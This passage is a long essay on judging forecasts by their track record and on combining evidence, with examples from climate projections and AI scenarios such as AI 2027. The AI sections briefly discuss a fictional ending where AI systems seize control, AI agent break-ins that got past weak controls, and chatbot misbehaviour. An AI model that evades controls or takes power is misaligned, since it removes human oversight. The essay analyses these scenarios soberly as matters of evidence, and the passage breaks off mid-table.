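Bayes' rule does not include when a theory was proposed, but most people find a prediction more impressive than an explanation fitted to the facts afterwards. Many philosophers of science have tried to say why.

Imre Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), called a line of theories progressive if it keeps predicting new facts, and degenerating if its supporters only patch it to catch up with events. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxists, who had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised countries and later explained why it came in Russia.

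His student John Worrall argued that what matters is whether the scientist used the fact to build the theory, not the timing. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general relativity gave the right amount in 1915 without any number he could have adjusted to fit it, so the old fact strongly supported the theory. A creationist who holds that God made the rocks with the fossils already in them can match any fossils. In Worrall's view, this kind of fit supports one version of a theory over others but gives no support to the basic idea they share.

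A curve with ten adjustable terms can pass through any ten data points, so it will fit them perfectly whether or not it describes the real process. That fit has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence for the curve. If the same curve then passes close to an eleventh point, that is evidence, because most wrong curves would have missed it.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober developed this idea in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). Overfitting means adjusting a theory to match the noise in the data as well as the pattern. The paper compares a scientist who fits a theory to all the data with one who fits a theory to only part of the data and predicts the rest. We usually can't see how much either scientist adjusted her theory, and the second scientist's successful predictions are a sign that she didn't overfit. But if we know that the first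 used a sound method to guard against overfitting, the second loses her advantage. The first may even have the better theory, since she worked from more data.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo says a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have produced a result that fit less well if the claim were false. An exam that everyone passes isn't a severe test of anyone's knowledge. Mayo doesn't use prior probabilities, but her second condition works much like requiring a large likelihood ratio. Her conditions apply to each claim separately, so a result can test one part of a scenario severely and another part not at all.

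### Old climate projections

Climate models often reproduce past temperatures well, but this is weak evidence if the modellers knew those temperatures when they adjusted uncertain parts of the model. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by comparing old projections only with what happened after their publication. It collected models published between 1970 and 2007, but its main results cover 17 projections, the latest from 2001, because the record since 2007 was too short to show much.

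A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed rates of warming included zero. On that test, 10 of the 17 projections matched the observed rate up to 2017, or up to the end of the projection if that came earlier. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

A model can get the physics right and still project the wrong temperature if the modellers assumed the wrong emissions. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences. They multiplied this ratio by 3.7, the forcing in watts per square metre from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

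implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

After this adjustment, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 model. The scenario he thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. The warming it projected per unit of forcing was consistent with observations.

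The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because a climate model is meant to estimate the warming from given emissions, and economists or governments have to say what the emissions will be. It can also lower a model's score. Gavin Schmidt (2019) explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* that one projection from 1970 predicted the temperature rise quite accurately only because two errors cancelled out. It was too sensitive to forcing and assumed too little of it, so it passed the unadjusted test and failed the adjusted one. The projections' average skill score was 0.69 on both tests, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, but the adjustment raised the scores of some later projections and lowered those of the earliest.

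The economist Ross McKitrick objects that the adjusted comparison looks more precise than it is. He argues that forcing drifts upwards without returning to a fixed trend, while temperature varies around one, and that fitting a straight line between two such series can produce error bars that are too narrow. When he used year-to-year changes instead, the models still didn't differ significantly from observations. But the range for the observed response ran from negative values to implausibly high ones, so almost any model would have passed the test. He also suspects that some models were right for the wrong reason, because the 1970s were unusually cold and natural variation may have added to the warming that followed.

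This is a fair warning against taking "14 of 17" too literally, since a projection can be consistent with observations merely because the error bars are wide. But McKitrick concedes that his own method discards much of the information in the data. A test that weak can neither confirm the models nor show that they are wrong. His objection to the straight-line method also does little to weaken the unadjusted result of 10 out of 17. He separately disputes the observed trends, calculating that removing the effects of El Niño and a volcanic eruption lowers the warming trend for 1988 to 2017 from 0.20 to 0.15 degrees a decade, which makes Hansen's overestimate larger.

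The 17 projections also provide far fewer than 17 independent tests. Three are scenarios from Hansen's 1988 model, and by McKitrick's list, five from the 1970s relied on only two estimates of how strongly the climate responds. All 17 were compared with the same temperature record. Schmidt works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, so he was partly evaluating his own institution's work, though he and his colleagues published their data and code.

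The earliest successful projections of warming support the physics most, because they date from a time when scientists thought the world had been cooling for several decades. Someone who extended that trend would not have expected rapid warming. By 2001, anyone could have done fairly well by extending the warming trend, so a successful projection from that year does much less to favour the physics over simple extrapolation.

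### The cooling after Pinatubo

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and gave climate modellers a much quicker test. Hansen and three colleagues estimated how much sunlight the volcanic haze would block, ran their model and published *Potential Climate Impact of Mount Pinatubo Eruption* in January 1992. They forecast a cooling of about half a degree Celsius, peaking in late 1992, and a return to record warmth later in the decade. The size and timing of the cooling were close to the forecast, and the later 1990s set new temperature records.

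This was a severe test, because a model that responded far too weakly or too strongly to a loss of sunlight would have got the size of the cooling wrong. Extending the warming trend would have missed the cooling. Hansen's group couldn't have fitted their model to the result, because most of the cooling hadn't happened when they made the forecast.

The success also gives some support to forecasts of warming. Brian Soden and colleagues reported in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (2002) that the air became drier as it cooled, and that a model reproduced the observed cooling only if it included the effect of this drying. Because water vapour traps heat, the drying caused further cooling. The same mechanism amplifies warming from greenhouse gases, so the theory that predicted the early result also implies the later one. However, the cooling was too brief to show much about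 slow responses such as those of the deep ocean.

### What the climate record leaves untested

Hausfather and colleagues tested only forecasts of the Earth's average surface temperature, not of regional rainfall, ice-sheet loss or the major Atlantic currents. Their adjustment assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing, and it worked badly for one of Hansen's scenarios, in which forcing stops rising after 2000.

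The most catastrophic climate forecasts often involve abrupt changes, in which part of the system passes a threshold and stops responding in proportion to warming. Two models could agree about gradual warming even though only one includes an ice sheet that collapses at three degrees. Both would have made the same projection for 2017, so its success can't favour either. A forecast of mass deaths also needs further steps, about harvests, migration and how governments respond. The good record on warming makes the first step very secure but barely changes the chances of the later ones.

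### The 2021 essay about 2026

AI forecasters have less physics to rely on, and some of them write scenarios instead. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI progress from 2022 to 2026. The magazine editor Clara Collier went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

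Kokotajlo correctly predicted that companies would spend more than $100 million training a model by 2023 and that huge numbers of people would talk to chatbots. He described models that write "notes to self" before answering, and groups of AI agents that check one another's work. He predicted an American fight with China over chips in 2024, but it began in 2022. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political worlds, which he now thinks he basically got wrong. He overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, and he thought agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy.

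In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024. The reader judged 19 totally correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 totally incorrect. The share of totally correct predictions fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024. The reader spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's.

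Even if the scoring was somewhat generous, this is a good result for such a detailed story. It supports Kokotajlo's method of predicting what AI companies would do next. But readers know about the essay partly because it did well, as with pundits who called a crash. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which presents Kokotajlo's next scenario and was written by one of its co-authors, recommends him because of the essay's success.

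The essay's success is weak evidence about catastrophe, because hardly any of the predictions that Collier discusses concern AI systems escaping human control. The closest prediction was that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could benefit from treachery, get confusing results and argue about them. They did, but this was likely whether or not AI is dangerous. When asked how much the essay's success should raise trust in his later work, Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either" and noted that the later scenario involves more technological transitions.

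### How the gradings of AI 2027 came out

That later scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a fictional company that automates its own AI research during 2027, after which progress accelerates until AI far surpasses people. The story has a "race" ending, in which the AI systems take control from humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, in which things go better. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for such AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

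AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, graded the first part of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February. It put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace and judged most of the qualitative ones on schedule. The percentage depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also by members of the project, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. It called the passage on mid-2026, in which China consolidates its AI companies and rushes to acquire computing power, more of a miss.

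The graders describe the scenario as roughly on track but slower. We should be careful with this description, because they worked out the speed afterwards, and almost any period of AI progress would match the story at some speed. Once they have used the data to set the speed, only two things are left to test: whether events come in the predicted order and whether different measures give the same speed. In the February grading, the speeds varied a lot:

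| Measure | Pace, where 100% matches AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | slightly above 100% |
| Length of coding tasks AI can do, against a curve from the scenario's underlying model | 104% |
| Length of coding tasks AI can do, against the curve originally published, which contained an error | 66% |
| Value of the leading company | 44% |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | 17% |

The blog Second Thoughts called the last figure the most important, with good reason, since the scenario's leap to superhuman AI depends on AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point, and that the speed-up had grown at roughly the rate they expected. They also noted that nobody can observe the speed-up directly. Their explanation is reasonable, but without direct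 observation, the scenario's central mechanism has had the least reliable test.

People outside the project reached broadly similar results. Of the 53 predictions that *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated in April 2026, 27 were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, 4 were behind, 13 were only starting to emerge and 9 were not yet testable. The person who runs the tracker has no connection with the project but hopes to create a sense of urgency. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that AI came close to the predicted score on a test of computer use, about a month late, though the comparison had to use a newer version of the test. The most telling assessment may come from FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had studied the project's models beforehand and expected slower progress. Its forecasters had found the scenario farfetched, but a year later they thought many of its specific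 predictions were close to reality.

### Capability and loss of control

Most of the successful predictions in these gradings concern what AI can do and how much money it makes. *AI 2027 Tracker* reports that predictions about safety and security came true early while those about capabilities ran late, but its main example of an early success is also a capability. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before a comparable model does so in the story. This ability increases the damage an AI could do if it acted against people, but provides little evidence about whether it would.

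The scenario's passages about 2025 made mostly cautious claims about the AI systems' motives. AI Futures Project admits that its description of how companies train models to follow rules was an easy prediction because it was already true at publication. The scenario took more of a risk in predicting that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. The grading lists a possible counterexample from July 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly prompted it. If this counts as a miss, AI behaved worse than the scenario predicted.

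We can treat AI 2027 as making two claims: that progress will be very fast, and that very fast progress will lead to a loss of control. Suppose a reader gives the first claim a 20% chance and the second, if the first is true, 30%. The chance of both is then 6%. If the early predictions come true, and this was four times as likely with very fast progress as without it, the first claim rises to 50% and the chance of both rises to 15%. The second claim stays at 30%. For a reader who gave the second claim 1%, the chance of both rises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

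How much the early successes support even the first claim depends on the rival view. Todd's scoring of AI forecasts showed that most people expected slower progress, so the scenario's successes count against their view. They count much less against Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and three of the AI 2027 group published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It describes a two-day workshop where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Both sides thought AI might soon match the best humans on most existing tests. If one side gave such a result a 70% chance and the other gave it 60%, the result would favor the first side by a likelihood ratio of only 1.17.

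The two sides also agreed that AI systems will keep misbehaving, often in ways that companies' tests don't detect. So a correct prediction of misbehaviour would do little to settle their dispute, which is about what happens as the systems improve. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other controls will help to manage AI even where training has not given it the right goals. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

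Second Thoughts concluded that the fast and gradual views differ little until AI can do virtually everything people can. Lifland disagreed. He expects evidence before then, but worries that it won't be obvious and that people won't change their minds. The break-ins of 2026 are more direct evidence about the disputed step than any test score, but the controls that failed were often carelessly designed. If well-designed controls kept working through several generations of better models, that would be evidence against the later chapters of AI 2027, however accurate the early ones were.

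## When do independent methods corroborate each other?

Seventeen climate projections, break-ins by agents from four AI companies and four surprising AI test results were all weaker evidence than their number suggested, because the items in each set had so much in common. The same problem arises when several methods point to the same catastrophe. A historical base rate, a computer model and a panel of experts might all put a risk high. But if the experts got their opinion from the model and the modellers took their main number from the base rate, the three results may be closer to one reason to believe the risk is high than to three.

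### Conditional independence

Two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one of them tells us nothing more about the other. Write H for the claim and A and B for the evidence. Both of these equations must then hold:

P(A and B if H is true) = P(A if H is true) × P(B if H is true)

P(A and B if H is false) = P(A if H is false) × P(B if H is false)

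Dividing the top equation by the bottom one gives the joint likelihood ratio, which is the ratio for A times the ratio for B. If either equation fails, multiplying the two ratios gives the wrong answer, except by coincidence.

Conditional independence is different from ordinary independence. Two smoke alarms in a house are not independent in the ordinary sense, because a fire should set off both, so hearing one makes it more likely that we will hear the other. They can still be conditionally independent, but only if a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. If both hang above the toaster, burnt toast will set off both, so the second alarm adds little evidence of a fire.

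Suppose three methods each support a catastrophic forecast with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the prior probability is 2%. If the methods are conditionally independent, the joint ratio is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and the probability rises to about 36%. If all three repeat one source, the joint ratio is still 3, and the probability rises only to about 6%.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose each method raises the alarm with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it isn't, but after one method has raised a false alarm, the other does so with probability 0.6. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the two together have a ratio of 4.5 instead of 9.

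Dependence can also make agreement stronger evidence. A manufacturer may have a reason to play down a danger that its insurer has a reason to exaggerate, so they seldom raise a false alarm together. Independent methods with these error rates would both raise a false alarm 9% of the time. If the manufacturer and insurer do so only 3% of the time, their joint ratio is 0.81/0.03, or 27.

Agreement between methods usually adds no support if each method is worthless on its own. If each method raises the alarm equally often with and without the danger, its likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying the ratios of any number of independent methods still gives 1. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) discusses theorems that philosophers have taken to show more generally that agreement between reports can add support for a claim only if each report supports it individually.

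### When all the methods share a flaw

We rarely know that two methods are independent, but we can allow for the chance that they aren't. Keep the error rates of 0.9 and 0.3, and add a 10% chance that a common flaw, such as a bad dataset, makes every method raise the alarm whether or not the danger is real. If the flaw is absent, the methods are conditionally independent. When n methods all raise the alarm, the joint ratio is

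(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ)

For three methods this is 0.756/0.124, or about 6. The table also shows how a prior of 2% would change and how likely the flaw is to be present.

| Methods, all raising the alarm | Joint ratio with no flaw possible | Joint ratio with a 10% chance of a flaw | Probability of the danger | Probability of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 5% | 26% |
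| 2 | 9 | 4.6 | 9% | 52% |
| 3 | 27 | 6.1 | 11% | 73% |
| 4 | 81 | 6.4 | 12% | 84% |
| 5 | 243 | 6.2 | 11% | 89% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 4.1 | 8% | 94% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 2.1 | 4% | 98% |

The ratio peaks at four methods and then falls. By that point, it is very unlikely that all the methods raised false alarms by separate accidents, so nearly all the remaining doubt is about the common flaw. Further unanimous alarms add to that doubt. Each sound method misses one danger in ten, so ten of them would all detect a real danger only 35% of the time, while ten methods with the flaw would all raise the alarm every time. Unanimity therefore becomes a sign of the flaw, and twenty alarms out of twenty are slightly weaker evidence of danger than a single alarm.

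If ten methods might share a flaw that would make all of them raise the alarm, one dissent can strengthen the case. When only nine raise the alarm, the flaw can't be present, so the joint ratio rises from 4 with ten alarms to about 2,800 with nine. That figure depends on the unrealistic assumption that the flaw never fails to produce an alarm. If the flaw instead gives each method a 95% chance of raising one, the ratio is 6 with ten alarms and 12 with nine, so a dissent still strengthens the case, but by much less. With only three or four methods, a dissent weakens the case, as it ordinarily would.

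The joint ratio falls after four methods partly because the methods sometimes miss a real danger. If they never did, the ratio would keep rising but never exceed 10, which is 1 divided by the 10% chance of a common flaw. For three imperfect methods, reducing that chance to 1% would raise the ratio from 6.1 to 20, while adding a fourth method would raise it only to 6.4. Someone with time for one more piece of work should usually spend it looking for the flaw.

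### Is varied evidence always stronger?

Scientists use different kinds of evidence to try to avoid shared flaws. The principle behind this, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, is that more varied evidence supports a claim more strongly, other things being equal. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, quotes earlier philosophers who called it a "truism" and an "undeniable element" of scientific method. Some also thought they had proved it from probability theory.

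Bovens and Hartmann (2002) pointed out in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the proofs assumed the evidence is certain to appear if the claim is true, which is rarely so. Without that assumption, they found counterexamples. In their model, instruments check for a sign of the claim. Reliable instruments always report correctly, and unreliable ones answer at random. In one case, the claim has a prior of 50%, and the sign appears 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 20% of the time. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability of the claim to 80%, but one positive report from each of two instruments raises it only to 77%.

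Repeating the test with the same instrument helps because an instrument that gives random results would rarely give two positives. The probability that the instrument is reliable rises from 20% to 38% after one positive result and to 76% after two. When tests of the same sign are repeated, positive results from one instrument give stronger support than positive results from two only if the prior probability that an instrument is unreliable and would give a negative result exceeds 50%. In this example, that probability is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The counterexample therefore never applies to an instrument we initially think is more than 50% likely to be reliable.

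François Claveau objected in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013) that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like this. He gives the example of a researcher who runs the same calculation on the same data twice. If the data are misleading, they will mislead equally both times. In 2011 the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. Claveau argues that an identical rerun would not have reassured anyone, because physicists suspected a systematic error, which would have recurred. Another experiment, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so it could help reveal a fault in OPERA's detector, though not every fault in the beam. The official explanation was a defect in OPERA's equipment.

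Claveau therefore assumed that an unreliable source has a fixed bias and always gives the same answer. Applying this assumption to Bovens and Hartmann's numbers reverses their result:

| If an unreliable instrument | Two positive reports from one instrument | One positive report from each of two instruments |
|---|---|---|
| answers at random each time | 80% | 77% |
| always gives the same answer | 65% | 77% |

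If an instrument's bias is fixed, its second report adds nothing to the 65% we had after the first. In Claveau's model, two fully independent sources are always better than one. He found exceptions only when comparing different degrees of partial independence, and only for sources at least 82% likely to be unreliable. It would be reasonable to ignore sources that bad.

*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, undermined that defence of the thesis. It distinguished variety in the sources from variety in the signs they report, and found that new signs from an old source can weaken the case for a hypothesis even when the source is probably reliable. Their numbers can be illustrated with an informant who is 75% likely to be reliable and who, if unreliable, has a one in three chance of being biased towards reporting an attack. The prior probability of an attack is 50%. The informant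 is asked about two signs of preparation, each of which appears a third of the time if an attack is coming and 1% of the time if not.

The probability of an attack rises to 79% when the informant reports one sign, then falls to 67% when the same informant also reports the other. It falls because an informant biased towards reporting an attack would certainly report both signs, whereas both would have only about an 11% chance of appearing even if an attack were coming. The chance that the informant is biased rises from 8% to 39% after one report and to 67% after two. If a separate, equally trustworthy informant had reported the other sign, the probability of an attack would have risen to 93%.

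This case is relevant to catastrophic forecasts because warning signs are often like the two in the story, unlikely even if the danger is real and very unlikely otherwise. If one person or organisation supplied a long list of different signs, the list's length may be better evidence about the supplier than about the danger, even though the signs look varied.

Claveau and Grenier also examined how common the failures are, and found that a slight increase in the variety of signs failed to strengthen the evidence in about 28% of their model's possible settings. They warn against reading this figure as a probability, since nobody knows which settings are typical of real research. They conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb with exceptions.

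Landes found that Claveau's measure of partial independence gives some combinations of events a negative probability, such as −0.3%, which is impossible. With a simpler measure, the exceptions in Claveau's 2013 model disappear. Landes shows that Claveau and Grenier's later paper has the same fault. The fault doesn't affect the informant's case, because that case compares one source with itself and doesn't use a measure of partial independence. Landes accepts that other counterexamples also hold. In *Variety of Evidence* (2020), Landes defines variety using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and finds that the thesis holds in many models, but not all.

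*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2021) models sources more realistically. A reliable source sometimes errs by accident, and a biased one reports a positive result too often but not always. For example, a reliable medical study might detect 80% of real effects and report an effect in 5% of cases where there is none. A biased study, perhaps one paid for by the drug's maker, might detect every real effect but also report one in half the cases where there is none. If half of all sources are biased, two positive studies have a joint ratio of 6.5 if they come from the same source and 10.7 if they come from different sources.

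The variety of evidence thesis fails in this model only if positive reports from the biased source are better evidence than positive reports from the reliable one. With these numbers, the biased source would have to report an effect in between 5% and 6.25% of cases where none exists, so it would hardly be biased. Osimani and Landes conclude that the thesis holds in most realistic cases, where biased sources are very biased. They add in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that the value of any evidence depends on what we assume about how it arose.

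It makes sense to repeat a method when the main worry is random error, and to use a different one when the main worry is bias. For example, combining the separate forecasts that Bridgewater's AI system makes of each event can reduce random error, but if the underlying model always underestimates some danger, the combined forecast will too. Bias is usually the bigger worry with catastrophic forecasts, since people and models tend to apply the same reasoning each time. A different method is therefore usually better, as long as it is reasonably trustworthy and doesn't share the old one's most likely flaw.

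### Robustness across models

Modelers face the same problem, because every model contains simplifications they know to be false. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins suggested studying a question with several models that each simplify it differently. If the models all give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. As Levins put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements and experiments. He called a result robust if people can reach it in several independent ways, and this kind of checking became known as robustness analysis.

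The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models guarantees a result only if at least one of the models is true. False models can agree because they share an assumption. Suppose that five models of a nuclear crisis differ in the number of missiles, the speed of decisions and the strength of alliances, but all assume that leaders receive accurate warnings. If every model gives a 0.1% chance of escalation, we have some reason to think that the details that differ between them don't matter much, but we have learned nothing about false warnings. If there is a 20% chance that the warnings are inaccurate, and inaccurate warnings raise the risk of escalation to 10%, the overall risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2%, which is roughly twenty times the models' estimate.

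Wimsatt described a real case of this danger. For years, mathematical models had suggested that natural selection between groups of organisms was too weak to matter much in evolution. In 1978, the biologist Michael Wade showed that the models agreed partly because they shared simplifications that made them easier to solve but also made selection between groups look weaker. Many assumed, for example, that migrants from all the groups mix in a single pool before forming new groups, which removes most of the differences between groups that such selection depends on. In Wade's experiments with flour beetles, selection between groups had large effects.

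Robustness analysis is still useful, though Orzack and Sober's objection limits what it can show. Modellers can vary one assumption at a time to find which ones the result depends on, then look for direct evidence about those. In the nuclear example, adding a sixth model that allows for false warnings would be more useful than adding many more that leave them out.

### A test of independence

To decide how much agreement is worth, we can start with one question about any two methods. If we learned that one of them had raised a false alarm, how much more would we expect the other to have done so too? If the answer is "not at all", and a similar question about missed dangers gets the same answer, we can multiply their ratios. Otherwise, we need to find out what connects their errors. Five kinds of connection cover most cases:

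| What the methods may share | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Would one bad dataset spoil them all? | Two studies of war use the same list of battle deaths |
| Assumptions | Is there a belief that none of them varies? | Every crisis model assumes accurate warnings |
| Training | Did the forecasters learn the subject from the same people or texts? | Two AI systems repeat an error from the same web pages |
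| Incentives | Would the same wrong answer benefit all of them? | Three institutes depend on funding for the hazard they assess |
| Knowledge of each other's answers | Did anyone see another figure before settling on their own? | Tournament entrants aim for a published median |

A feature the methods share is a problem only if it could produce the observed answer when the claim is false. Using the same arithmetic isn't a problem, for example, and incentives to give low estimates can't explain why every estimate was high. For each shared feature that is a serious problem, we should estimate the chance that it has misled all the methods at once and use that chance in place of the 10% in the common-flaw formula. The estimate will be rough, but leaving it out amounts to assuming the chance is zero.

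The test can also show that agreement deserves more credit than it gets. For example, estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide draw on records of both ancient climates and recent warming, and these records have mostly different weaknesses.

In a hypothetical survey, 100 biologists give an average estimate of 10% for the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic this century. Most of them have read the same few essays on the subject, share the essays' assumption that making a pathogen is the hardest step for an attacker, and rely on the same small set of past outbreaks and laboratory accidents. Many trained in the same departments, and some work on preventing such pandemics. Many had also seen an earlier survey that gave the same figure.

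If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 100 biologists provide about as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones, and so would 1,000. A larger survey would measure biologists' opinion more precisely, but we wouldn't learn much more about pandemics from it.

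Selection can also create agreement. Suppose 1,000 people read the essays and the argument convinces only 100. If 80% of the convinced readers and 5% of the others go on to work on the problem, the field will have 80 believers and 45 doubters. In a survey of the field, 64% would accept an argument that convinced only 10% of its readers. The same effect may inflate the estimates of panels on AI risk when their members chose the subject because the risk worried them.

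The biologists' answers are still evidence. Many capable people have looked for mistakes in the essays, so someone would probably have found an obvious error of logic or biology. The survey is therefore a fairly good check on the reasoning, but a poor check on facts that everybody took from the same source. Organisers could learn more by asking each respondent for a number before showing any other figures, and then asking which argument or dataset the number depends on most. If 80 people name the same essay, the organisers should treat those answers as roughly one line of evidence and focus on checking that essay. They could also ask people who have studied laboratory accidents or failed attacks but haven't read the essay.

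## What happens when lines of evidence are combined or conflict?

Climate scientists have gone further than most in testing whether their methods are independent. They want to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles, because the most alarming projections depend on a high value. In 1979 an American scientific panel put it between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees Celsius. In 2013 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gave the same range, with at least a 66% chance that it contained the true value.

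In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) combined three lines of evidence: scientists' understanding of processes such as cloud formation, the warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates. Together, these narrowed the 66% range for climate sensitivity to between 2.6 and 3.9 degrees.

### Combining three lines on the climate

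The process evidence is the easiest to follow in numbers. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4.0 extra watts per square metre. As the planet warms, it sheds more heat to space, and the warming stops when the two balance:

climate sensitivity = extra heat trapped ÷ extra heat shed per degree of warming

Sherwood and colleagues added up the effects of clouds, water vapour, ice and so on, and estimated that the planet sheds 1.30 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Dividing 4.0 by 1.30 gives a sensitivity of 3.1 degrees. If the true figure for heat shed is one standard deviation higher, the sensitivity is 2.3 degrees, and if it is one lower, the sensitivity is 4.7. Symmetric uncertainty about the heat shed therefore produces lopsided uncertainty about the warming, which is one reason high sensitivities are so hard to rule out.

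The historical record gives about 1.07 watts per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.55. If the two estimates are independent, the best combination weights each by 1 divided by its variance (the standard deviation squared). This gives 1.21 watts per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.34, which is smaller than that of either estimate alone. The corresponding sensitivity is 3.3 degrees.

Sherwood and colleagues' full calculation multiplied the likelihoods from all the lines of evidence, including two from ancient climates. The coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, was 3 to 7 degrees colder than preindustrial times, and a warm period about 3 million years ago was 1 to 5 degrees warmer. The historical record is the strongest evidence against a low sensitivity, but it is weak evidence against a high one, because haze from pollution may have hidden much of the warming.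 The ice age is the strongest evidence against a high sensitivity. A sensitivity of 6 degrees would require both the largest plausible cooling and ice sheets that had less than half the effect most studies estimate.

To test whether the lines were independent, Sherwood and colleagues listed possible mistakes and asked whether each would push several lines in the same direction. Some would push them in opposite directions. For example, if airborne particles cool the planet less than scientists think, the sensitivity estimated from the historical record is too high, but the estimate from the ice age, which was much dustier, is too low. Sherwood and colleagues ignored errors like this because they partly cancel out.

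Sherwood and colleagues found one serious risk shared by the process evidence and the historical evidence. The tropical oceans have warmed in an uneven pattern that affects clouds and that climate models don't fully reproduce. Sherwood and colleagues assumed that this pattern was mostly temporary. If it is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, both lines of evidence overstate the sensitivity. They gave the two estimates a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.21, which raised the combined standard deviation from 0.34 to about 0.37. The 90% range from the two lines widened only from 2.2–6.9 degrees to 2.1–7.4 degrees, because most of the uncertainty in each estimate was independent of the other.

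They also left evidence out. A burst of warming 56 million years ago seemed to support their result, but scientists reconstruct its temperature in much the same way as that of the later warm period, so the two probably share errors. Finally, in case they had missed a connection, they removed whole lines of evidence:

| Evidence used | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All lines | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
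| Without process evidence | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without the ice age | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without any ancient climates | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| All lines, but a prior that treats every sensitivity as equally likely | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |

The lower end of the climate sensitivity estimate hardly changes when any one line of evidence is left out. The upper end, which matters more for catastrophe, depends much more on the evidence from ancient climates and on the prior. The IPCC raised its own lower limit in its next report, but as Marvel and Webb (2025) note in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, it had only "medium confidence" in the upper limit.

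### Lewis's lower estimate

Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, reran the assessment in 2022 with the same basic framework. His 66% range was 1.75 to 2.7 degrees, which barely overlaps with the original. In Lewis (2025), *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”*, he shows how the estimate fell as he made one change after another:

| Changes, each added to the ones above | Median (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
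|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues' result | 3.1 | 2.3–4.7 |
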